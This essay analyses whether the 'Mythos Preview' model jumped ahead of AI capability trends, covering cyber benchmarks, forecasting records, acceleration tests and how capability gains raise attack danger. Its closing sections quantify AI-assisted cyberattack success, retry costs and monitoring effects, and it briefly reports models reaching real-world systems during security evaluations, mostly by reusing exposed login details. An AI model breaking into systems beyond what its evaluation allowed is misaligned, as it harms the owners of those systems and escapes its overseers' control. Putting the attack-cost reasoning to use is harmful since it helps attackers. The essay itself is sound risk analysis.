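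*How good is Mythos?* and Epoch AI both used public cyber results, but their estimates differ by a factor of about nine, partly because of their methods. The May analysis converts each test score p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which removes the distortion near zero and 100 per cent. It then fits a line to the record scores before Mythos Preview and calculates how many months later that line would have reached the model's score. To pool the tests, it repeats the calculation many times on resampled data and takes the median across tests each time. The 90th percentile of these medians is 2.6 months for Mythos Preview and 4.8 months for GPT-5.5. The newsletter's author called this a sanity check, not a formal meta-analysis.

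A median can hide a large gain if most of the tests are poor at detecting it. If a model is eight months ahead of the trend on two demanding tests and level with it on three nearly saturated ones, its median lead is zero. In Epoch AI's combined index, however, nearly saturated tests have little effect on a very strong model's score. Epoch AI attributes much of Mythos Preview's lead to ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and a set of financial programs that Anthropic had collected for testing exploits.

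The May estimate and Epoch AI's figure also cover different skills. CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that was one of the few sources for the May estimate, tests how well a model reads reports about attackers and writes rules for detecting them. Mythos Preview scored almost exactly what the trend predicted on it, but that is weak evidence about whether the model had become much better at building exploits. Nearly all the benchmarks behind Epoch AI's figure concern attack, mostly exploit-building, so the figure doesn't show how much better the model became at finding vulnerabilities.

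### Early and later checkpoints

The most important cause of the disagreement was the mix-up between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. AISI gave each model ten attempts at each of its two ranges, and the number of completed attempts changed as follows:

| Model and range | First report | Later report |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 (early checkpoint) | 6 of 10 (newer checkpoint) |
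| Mythos Preview, "Cooling Tower" | 0 (early checkpoint) | 3 of 10 (newer checkpoint) |
| GPT-5.5, "The Last Ones" | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, "Cooling Tower" | 0 | 0 of 10 |

AISI listed one more success for GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones" in its later report than in its earlier one, and did not explain the change. This hardly affects the comparison, because a difference of one success in ten attempts can easily come from chance.

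*How good is Mythos?* appeared before the later results. It described Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as tied. It also argued that finishing "The Last Ones" did not require a large jump, because Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the range's 32 steps in its best attempt. This was a fair reading of the early checkpoint, which Epoch AI agrees was very close to GPT-5.5. However, Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners the stronger version, and Epoch AI's seven-month estimate applies to that version.

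The May estimate had the same problem, because its AISI and Microsoft results both came from the early checkpoint. Of the cyber tests it discusses, only CyberGym used the final version, because Anthropic ran that test itself. AISI's report named only GPT-5.5, but some readers assumed the institute had tested GPT-5.5-cyber, a different version of OpenAI's model.

The later AISI results settled this part of the dispute. They showed that the April version of Mythos Preview was clearly stronger than the early one, so claims that Mythos Preview was merely level with GPT-5.5 do not apply to the April version.

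### Saturated and faulty tests

*How good is Mythos?* treats CyberGym as the strongest evidence against a large jump. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent, almost exactly on the trend, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 per cent. The argument depends on CyberGym having room for higher scores, and Epoch AI suspected that it had almost none. The prompt does not make clear that models must use only the described weakness, and Anthropic says leading models cause a crash at least 95 per cent of the time when any weakness counts.

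The difference in ability implied by the gap of 1.3 percentage points depends heavily on the assumed maximum score. If a perfect model could score 100 per cent, Mythos Preview's odds of success were about 9 per cent better than GPT-5.5's. If the unclear prompt limited even a perfect model to 85 per cent, Mythos Preview would have fallen about 2 per cent short of that maximum and GPT-5.5 nearly 4 per cent, making Mythos Preview's odds about 71 per cent better.

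In April Anthropic recommended CyberGym as a better guide to ability than security puzzles, but in July it dropped the benchmark as saturated. Newer tests on which scores could still rise, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed a large gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. That gap was also evidence against the May estimate.

Faulty tests can exaggerate a jump as well. The largest lead reported in *How good is Mythos?* is ten months, on a set of 500 programming problems called SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had found at least 16.4 per cent of the problems to be invalid, mostly because the automatic checks rejected correct solutions. A model that solved only the valid problems could score at most 83.6 per cent, but Mythos Preview scored 93.9 per cent, so it must have passed more than half of the invalid ones. *How good is Mythos?* suggests that the model may have memorised solutions from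 its training data, but Anthropic had concluded that memorisation was not a primary explanation for the improvement.

The lead also looks long partly because scores on this benchmark had barely moved for almost a year, and dividing a gain by a very slow rate of improvement gives a large number of months. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer and better benchmark of the same kind, the lead was about three months.

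### One developer's trend or the whole industry's

Anthropic's trend line includes only Claude models. If a company's models have always trailed the industry's best by four months and a new one catches up, that model is four months ahead of the company's trend, even though the industry's best has advanced as expected.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued that something like this had happened. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's general scale to compare Mythos Preview with other companies' models. He found that it broke the Claude trend but was not an acceleration for the industry. Claude models had usually scored well below OpenAI's on this scale, and Mythos Preview moved narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputed that the analysis was meaningful.

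The conversion between the two scales may be unreliable. Anthropic had warned that few tests and models linked its internal scores to the public ones, and that the two scales were not directly comparable. Opus 4.6 scores 155.2 on Epoch AI's scale and about 152.5 on Anthropic's, a difference equal to more than two months of progress at 13.6 points a year. Todd also relays a report that Anthropic had fixed its scale to the wrong version of an older model, which made its numbers too high. If the report is right, correcting the error would bring Mythos Preview closer to the industry's trend, but it would not change the five-month lead on Anthropic's own chart, because shifting or stretching the whole scale leaves the number of months the same.

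*How good is Mythos?* converted Anthropic's scores and found that Mythos Preview was 1.6 months ahead of the industry. A conversion of Anthropic's data is not independent evidence either, but the newsletter also made an estimate without Anthropic's index. It ran the model's published scores on individual benchmarks through Epoch AI's public code, which put the model about one month ahead, or two months with what the newsletter considered a better choice of benchmarks. This gives Naam's conclusion about general ability some support that does not depend on his conversion.

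The blogger thezvi accepted the comparison but thought the Claude trend was the right one for forecasting. If earlier Claude models scored poorly on Epoch AI's index because of lasting weaknesses, Mythos Preview probably shares them, and catching up despite them is a real change. This argument is sound for predicting Anthropic's next model, but the industry's trend is better for predicting when any company will first reach a given ability.

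The two indexes may also emphasize different skills. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch AI's. If so, a model that improved mostly at long coding tasks would show a larger jump on Anthropic's index.

However, catching up cannot explain the cyber result, because Epoch AI's cyber index includes models from several developers and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of their combined trend. The evidence fits a modest lead over the industry in general ability and a much larger lead in building exploits.

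### Equal tokens or equal cost

AISI gave the models the same number of tokens, but *How good is Mythos?* estimates that a token from Mythos Preview cost four to five times as much as one from GPT-5.5. A budget that buys 20 million tokens from Mythos Preview therefore buys 80 to 100 million from GPT-5.5. Longer runs improve results on AISI's ranges, so if two models tie with equal tokens, the one with cheaper tokens should win on an equal budget. On that basis, GPT-5.5 would probably have beaten the early checkpoint.

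A more expensive model can make up for its price by using fewer tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Mythos Preview scored 86.9 per cent against 83.7 per cent for Opus 4.6. As thezvi points out, Mythos Preview used about a fifth as many tokens, but each cost five times as much, so it was only slightly better per dollar.

Whether to compare models at equal tokens or equal cost depends on the purpose of the comparison, so new test results can't settle it. Comparing at equal tokens is reasonable for tracking how models improve, since prices change for commercial reasons. Equal cost matters more for judging what an attacker with a limited budget could do, but less if the attacker is a government that can pay for either model.

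### Announcement dates and release dates

The number of months a model is ahead of trend also depends on the date given to each model. *How good is Mythos?* dated most models from their general release but had to date Mythos Preview from its announcement, because it had no general release. The newsletter pointed out that this makes Mythos Preview look further ahead. Developers often show strong results, or give a few companies access, well before a model's general release.

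Three dates are available for Mythos Preview and its successors. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February, the company announced the model on 7 April, and on 9 June it released the first model of this class to the public, under the name Claude Fable 5. Keeping the score and the line fixed, the five-month lead would change as follows:

| Date used for Mythos Preview's score | Lead over Anthropic's earlier trend |
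|---|---|
| 24 February, first wide internal use | 6.5 months |
| 7 April, announcement | 5.1 months |
| 9 June, first public release of a model in this class | 3.0 months |

The February figure is too generous, because the early version was probably weaker than the one Anthropic announced and other models also spend time in internal use. The June figure is too harsh, because the model had improved by the time Anthropic released it.

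The June release largely answered the objection on general ability. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been. The lead therefore remained when Anthropic dated a model of this class from its public release.

The date of public access to the hacking ability was still unclear, because Fable 5's safeguards pass cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In June, ordinary customers could buy the new general ability but not the full hacking ability.

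### A single jump or the start of an acceleration

The later models also helped show whether Mythos Preview had started a faster trend. In its April card, Anthropic considered whether AI systems were already speeding up its research. If they were, each model would help build a better successor, and the gains should grow.

After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic concluded that human research had produced the gains it could identify, but it kept the details secret. Its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that even a fourfold increase would less than double the overall pace of progress, because research also needs computing power. Todd reports that Greenblatt estimated the staff were actually about 1.6 times as productive, which would raise the pace of progress by only about a fifth.

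Todd thought the jump was more likely to be a fluke or the result of an unusually large increase in training computation than a lasting acceleration. Anthropic charged about five times as much for the model as for its previous best, which suggests that the model was about five times as large. A company can make such an increase once and then be unable to repeat it at the same rate. Todd said in advance that the test would be whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend.

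In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi placed Opus 4.7 "almost exactly on the line" and took this as support for the view that Mythos Preview's extra size explained its lead. But Anthropic released the two models only nine days apart, so Mythos Preview had little time to contribute to the smaller Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 followed in May. Anthropic gave it 155.5 points, compared with 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview on the same set of tests.

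Mythos 5 was a better test because it was the first model to surpass Mythos Preview. Anthropic scored it at 161.3, 2.4 points above the best version of Mythos Preview. Progress after the jump had continued at almost exactly the old rate of 13.6 points a year, which predicts a gain of about 2.35 points in the nine weeks between the two announcements. METR tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, although the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on what the model could do.

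This pattern fits a one-off jump of about five months. It is evidence against gains already compounding from one model to the next, though estimates for two models, with wide error bars, aren't enough to rule out a mild acceleration.

In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 points, making it the first Opus model above the old trend. Anthropic saw no further change in slope but called the picture "not conclusive". If Opus 5 is about the same size as earlier Opus models, size alone can no longer explain scores above the old trend.

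The advance in exploit-building had also spread to other models. Opus 4.8 produced two complete exploits in repeated attempts at the 41 vulnerabilities in ExploitBench, while Opus 5 produced 99 and Mythos 5 produced 132. Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and attributed the model's skill to general improvement.

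## When a jump is surprising

How surprising a jump is depends on how unlikely it was under an earlier forecast. Distance from the trend line alone is not enough to judge this, because results always scatter around a trend. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of trend on cyber tests. That would be very surprising if earlier models had always landed within a few weeks of the line, but not if they had often missed it by half a year.

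To measure the surprise, a forecaster needs to know how large forecast errors usually are. Suppose results follow a bell curve centred on the trend, with a standard deviation of s months, so that about two thirds fall within s months of the trend. The chance of a result at least seven months ahead is then 1 − Φ(7/s), where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z standard deviations.

| Standard deviation of errors | Seven months, in standard deviations | Chance of a result at least seven months ahead |
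|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.33 | 1% |
| 4.2 months | 1.65 | 5% |
| 6 months | 1.17 | 12% |

The middle row shows the effect of imperfect measurement. If forecasts err by three months and the test independently errs by another three, the combined error is √(3² + 3²) = 4.2 months, which turns a one-in-a-hundred result into a one-in-twenty result.

The standard deviation should come from predictions made in advance. A trend line usually fits the old models used to draw it better than it predicts new ones, so the scatter of the old models makes forecasts look more accurate than they are. Informal expectations are harder to use. AISI's chief executive had expected the Zero Energy range to hold for a lot longer, but he gave no odds, so nobody can calculate how improbable he thought the result was.

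### Many releases give many chances of a jump

Suppose developers release 20 models, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being a large jump. The chance that none of them is a large jump is 0.95^20, or 36 per cent. The chance of at least one is therefore 64 per cent, and the chance of two or more is 26 per cent.

If one of those models turns out to be a jump, that should surprise someone who picked it in advance, but not someone who watched all 20 and then talked about the most impressive one, even though the model and its score are the same. Real releases are not independent, because companies copy each other's techniques and buy the same chips, so jumps are more likely to come in clusters, with longer quiet periods between them.

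### Predictable averages and unpredictable abilities

A model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but its specific abilities are much harder to forecast. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) drew this distinction.

Time horizons have the same limitation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50 per cent horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon predicts the average well, but it is little help in predicting whether the model will succeed at a particular task of that length.

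Experts also disagree about the average rate of progress over longer periods. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Given that range, few outcomes by 2030 would be very surprising.

### The record from 2021 to 2025

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the forecast was 12.7 per cent and the result was 50.3 per cent. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, the forecast was 57 per cent and the result was about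 68 per cent. Both results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than predicted, but resistance to deliberately distorted images improved more slowly than predicted.

The MATH result appeared on the day the question closed. The previous best score was about 7 per cent, so a day earlier the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. They had still put far too little probability on a big leap. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter, but that explains only part of their error. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 for a forecast without such limits. The actual score of 50.3 per cent was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

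Forecasts for the following year were better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. Forecasters on the public site Metaculus did about as well, but the MMLU result again fell far outside the range that Hypermind's forecasters gave.

A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events in many fields). Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known. On four AI questions, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and the experts 24.6 per cent. Their biggest miss was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad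 in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so a general habit of underrating technology cannot explain their errors about AI.

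Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, they did not beat a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend formula. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen, which favours simple formulas, but both formulas would have failed badly on MATH in 2022.

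### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

By 2025 forecasters had several years of surprises to learn from. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people. Most were early in their AI careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
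| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters underestimated AI's gains in security and revenue, and overestimated its gains in programming. Some had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, the security benchmark, because these would attract scrutiny. The revenue forecasts used an out-of-date baseline, but Epoch AI found that typical forecasts would have been well short even with a current one.

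The FrontierMath forecast looks nearly perfect partly because of luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24 per cent, far above the previous best of 2 per cent. The median forecast was about 30 per cent too low before the announcement and about 10 per cent too high after it.

Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the result. The result fell within 87 per cent of these ranges for SWE-bench Verified, 70 per cent for Cybench and 58 per cent for revenue. The average across all seven questions with such ranges was 77 per cent, so the group judged its own uncertainty fairly well, though seven outcomes are too few to show that this will last. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected them later.

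Forecasts for 2026 have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April, when the longest 80 per cent time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview.

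Part of the surprise came from the panel's forecast that the horizon would grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, which means doubling about every seven months. AISI had calculated from METR's data that the horizon had recently been doubling every 4.2 months, which would have given about six hours by the end of the year. Anyone who had extended that recent trend would have been less surprised than the panel.

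Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and later joined METR, also underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 she predicted that the 50 per cent horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she considered this much too low and guessed over 100 hours. METR had just estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for Opus 4.5. But the 95 per cent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the new model might have barely improved on the old one or might already have passed her 80th percentile for December. Her stronger evidence was that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once.

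Cotra had also predicted whether AI would manage ten specific tasks by December. She scored the predictions in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), and judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had expected. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of her predictions, and several systems had earned full marks at that year's Olympiad. Video was about on schedule, and no AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra noted that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

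Forecasts missed by even more in mathematics. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), reported that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered in August and September 2025. A year later, Live Science reported in September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. If the experts' 60 per cent came from an equal chance in each year, they had given a success that early about a 6 per cent chance.

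### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

If forecasters keep guessing too low, progress may have sped up, or they may have misjudged a steady trend. To find out which, Epoch AI tested eight curves in April 2026. They ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. A flexible curve can almost always fit old data, so Epoch AI compared how well the curves predicted later data. It fitted each curve to data from the early models, measured the curve's errors over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated.

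A single straight line was not the best fit on three of the four measures: Epoch AI's general index, the logarithm of METR's 50 per cent time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several steadily accelerating curves fitted almost as well on individual measures, so the test does not show whether the pace changed once or kept increasing. The cause is also uncertain, because developers began using more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and more computing power per answer at about the same time.

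The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such tight limits. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

The three measures that sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. METR has since tried tasks that need more judgement, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's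 staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are weaker at judgement, but finding out whether their judgement is also improving more slowly would take repeated measurements over time.

In the summer of 2024, nobody could have drawn the second line in Epoch AI's best-fitting description, because no reasoning models were public yet. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line drawn through the data that September would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Extending a trend works until something changes it, and such a change is hard to predict from the trend alone.

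### The case that growth will slow

If one new technique caused the acceleration, growth may slow when that technique stops producing gains. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) makes this case using METR's data. It fits an S-shaped curve, which rises faster and faster until an inflection point, then slows and levels off, and it puts the inflection point in June 2025.

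That simple curve failed almost immediately. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after the supposed inflection, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, so the ceiling would be less than about five hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added its estimate for Opus 4.6 to its public list. The estimate was far above that ceiling, and even the bottom of its interval was 5.3 hours.

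Their second model, which is harder to dismiss, treats a system's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. They proved that if each technique takes off as the previous one levels off, the product of several such curves grows roughly exponentially until the last technique levels off. Past exponential growth could therefore be followed by a plateau unless researchers find another technique of similar power. The fitted model put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026, and its forecast diverged from METR's only after early July.

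METR objects to fitting S-curves in general, because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential and tiny differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested their model only on the data they fitted it to, and offered it as a plausible alternative. METR reported continued exponential growth in November, which counts against a plateau on checkable tasks but covers only a few months after the two forecasts diverged.

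### "It was on trend, so there is no cause for alarm"

This inference fails because an expected development can still be dangerous, as the cyberattacks of autumn 2026 showed. In another example, from the 2025 survey, forecasters gave a 60 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium that year. OpenAI did raise it, which means it judged the risk to be higher than before even though forecasters had expected the change.

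AI systems' underlying ability can also start improving faster while their time horizons stay on trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. If horizons kept doubling at the same rate after models passed 30 minutes, the models' underlying ability must have been improving faster.

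The inference is sound only if people had already prepared for the ability that the trend predicted, so that an on-trend result gives them no new reason to change their plans. But forecasters have been worse at predicting risk than test scores. In the 2025 survey, they gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to high. OpenAI did raise it, and Epoch AI thinks many respondents had underestimated how much models could help people without expertise.

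### "It was a surprise, so progress has sped up"

A surprising jump can come from a poor forecast, a lucky model or a real acceleration. How much it should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the jump was under each explanation. In an invented example, a forecaster starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that progress has accelerated. If it has, each release has a 20 per cent chance of showing a large jump. If progress has not accelerated, the chance is 5 per cent.

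| What the forecaster sees | Chance without acceleration | Chance with acceleration | Belief in acceleration afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One release, chosen in advance, is a jump | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| At least one of 20 releases is a jump | 64% | 99% | 28% |
| Two releases, both chosen in advance, are jumps | 0.25% | 4% | 80% |

A repeated jump changes the estimate much more than a jump that people notice only because they were watching 20 releases. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) applies this reasoning. It treats two models that beat expectations as only a small update, since some variation is normal, but gives more weight to the next models beating expectations again.

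Surprise also depends on who made the forecast. In 2025, progress on Cybench was faster than most survey respondents had predicted. But Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) pushed back its expected date for full automation of AI research after unusually fast progress, which its writer had thought quite plausible, did not arrive.

Measuring the rate of progress over many models gives better evidence of acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports such an estimate, based on Anthropic's own capabilities index. The period includes Mythos Preview's lead of about five months. If progress averaged 1.9 times the earlier rate over a full year, that would be almost eleven months of extra progress, and Mythos Preview's lead would explain less than half of it.

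METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence for this. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders therefore have a number for the acceleration but little of the evidence needed to judge whether it will continue.

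## How a modest gain can become dangerous

A dangerous capability is an ability that someone could use to do serious harm. Danger also depends on who has access to the model, whether any of them want to cause harm, and whether the target's defences are ready in time. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, the model had a dangerous capability, but few people could misuse it. If the company had published the weights instead, the danger would have been much greater, even though the capability was the same.

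These conditions roughly multiply. If a new model is three times as likely as the old one to complete an attack, but only a tenth as many would-be attackers can get it, the expected number of successful attacks falls by about 70 per cent. A weak model that anyone can download can therefore be more dangerous than a strong one that few people can use.

A modest gain in capability leads to a large increase in danger if four premises hold:

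1. Serious harm requires a whole chain of steps.
2. The new model completes chains that the old one could not, at a price attackers can afford.
3. Someone willing to cause harm gets access to the model.
4. Defenders do not adapt first.

### Serious harm requires a whole chain of steps

*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) argues that sophisticated cyberattacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, which helps explain why they played a fairly small part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If one failed step can stall such an attack, a small gain in reliability at every step makes success much more likely, as in the 32-step calculation.

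But a lot of harm takes only a few steps. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. Martin reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. The title of NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* describes criminals' use of AI agents in much the same way.

A modest gain makes much less difference to short attacks than to long ones. If an attack has four steps, raising a model's reliability per step from 90 to 95 per cent raises its chance of finishing from 66 to 81 per cent. Over 32 steps, the same improvement makes the model almost six times as likely to finish.

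The premise is therefore false for many everyday break-ins, which the older model could already manage and the newer one mainly makes faster and cheaper. It holds for long operations that used to require a skilled team, such as crossing a large company's network to reach its backups.

### The new model completes chains the old one could not

An attacker with an older model might have completed the same chain by trying repeatedly. A model that is 90 per cent reliable at each of 32 steps finishes in 3.4 per cent of runs. If the runs are independent, it has about a 50 per cent chance of finishing at least once in 20 runs (1 − 0.966^20).

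Those 20 runs would cost only about $1,700. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a price of roughly $85 for a 100-million-token run on a cyber range with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The table uses that price for three hypothetical models.

| Reliability per step | Success in one run | At least one success in 20 runs | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
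| 90% | 3.4% | 50% | $2,500 |
| 95% | 19% | 99% | $440 |
| 98% | 52% | over 99.9% | $160 |

Raising the reliability of each step from 90 to 98 per cent multiplies the score on a single run by fifteen, but it only doubles the chance of succeeding within 20 runs. If an attacker wants to break into one particular network and can make 20 attempts, the danger therefore only doubles. The cheaper, older model was already dangerous, and the danger rose much less than the score.

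A criminal gang that will take any victim, by contrast, wants as many successes as possible for its money. If the new model costs the same to run, the gang's cost per success falls to a fifteenth, so the danger rises as much as the score does. If the new model costs five times as much to run, as Mythos Preview did compared with Anthropic's previous best, the cost per success falls only to about a third.

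The 50 per cent figure also assumes that the runs are independent, and real runs often are not. Suppose the older model succeeds half the time on 6.8 per cent of networks and never on the rest. Its average is still 3.4 per cent, but 20 runs against one randomly chosen network have only about a 7 per cent chance of at least one success. An attacker who tries 20 different networks once each still has about a 50 per cent chance of at least one success, so repeated failures on the same network do little to protect the public as a whole.

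Retries don't help if the model lacks a skill that the attack requires. UK AISI and NIST's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3, and their results include an example of each situation. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 finished one run in ten, while the two best models finished six and seven in ten. More runs might make up that difference. But on the 41 vulnerabilities in ExploitBench, Kimi K3 produced no exploit that could run an attacker's code, while the leading American models averaged 20. There is no sign that more attempts would have closed that gap.

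One success in ten runs is also weak evidence about how much retries would help, because it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 per cent. At the bottom of that range, 20 more runs would have a 5 per cent chance of producing a success, and at the top they would almost certainly produce one.

### When failed attempts have a cost

Retries are least risky when attackers work on their own copy of a program, because nobody else sees their failed attempts to find a flaw or build an exploit. On a live network, a failed attempt can alert the defenders.

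Suppose each attempt has a probability p of success, and each failure has a probability d of getting the attacker shut out for good. If the attacker keeps trying until they get in or are shut out, their chance of getting in is p / (p + d(1 − p)).

| Chance that a failure ends the attack | Older model (p = 3.4%) | Newer model (p = 52%) | Newer model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | None |
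| 5% | 41% | 96% | 2.3 times |
| 20% | 15% | 84% | 5.6 times |
| 50% | 7% | 68% | 10 times |
| 100% | 3.4% | 52% | 15 times |

Good monitoring reduces the danger from both models, but far more for the less reliable one. On an unwatched network, a patient attacker is nearly as dangerous with the older model as with the newer one, but when the network is closely watched, the danger rises almost as much as the score does.

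Results from an undefended range such as "The Last Ones" correspond to the top row. A developer that hosts its own model can also make failures have consequences, by spotting suspicious use and banning the account. It can't do that once people run the model on their own machines.

### Whether cheaper models already find the same flaws

Nobody sees a failed search for vulnerabilities, so older or smaller models may have been dangerous at this task before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's count of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations was about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and about 3.6 times the baseline in May.

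The organisations were also searching harder, with help from Anthropic's credits and a separate OpenAI programme called Daybreak. If they did three times as much searching in May as in 2025, they found only about 1.2 times as many flaws for each unit of effort. Searchers usually find the easiest flaws first, so tripling the effort should less than triple the count, and the model would account for more of the increase than that figure suggests. Without a figure for the effort, we can't tell from the counts how much better the model was.

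Individual companies' results have the same problem. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with its usual five to ten a month. The company was also making a special effort at the time.

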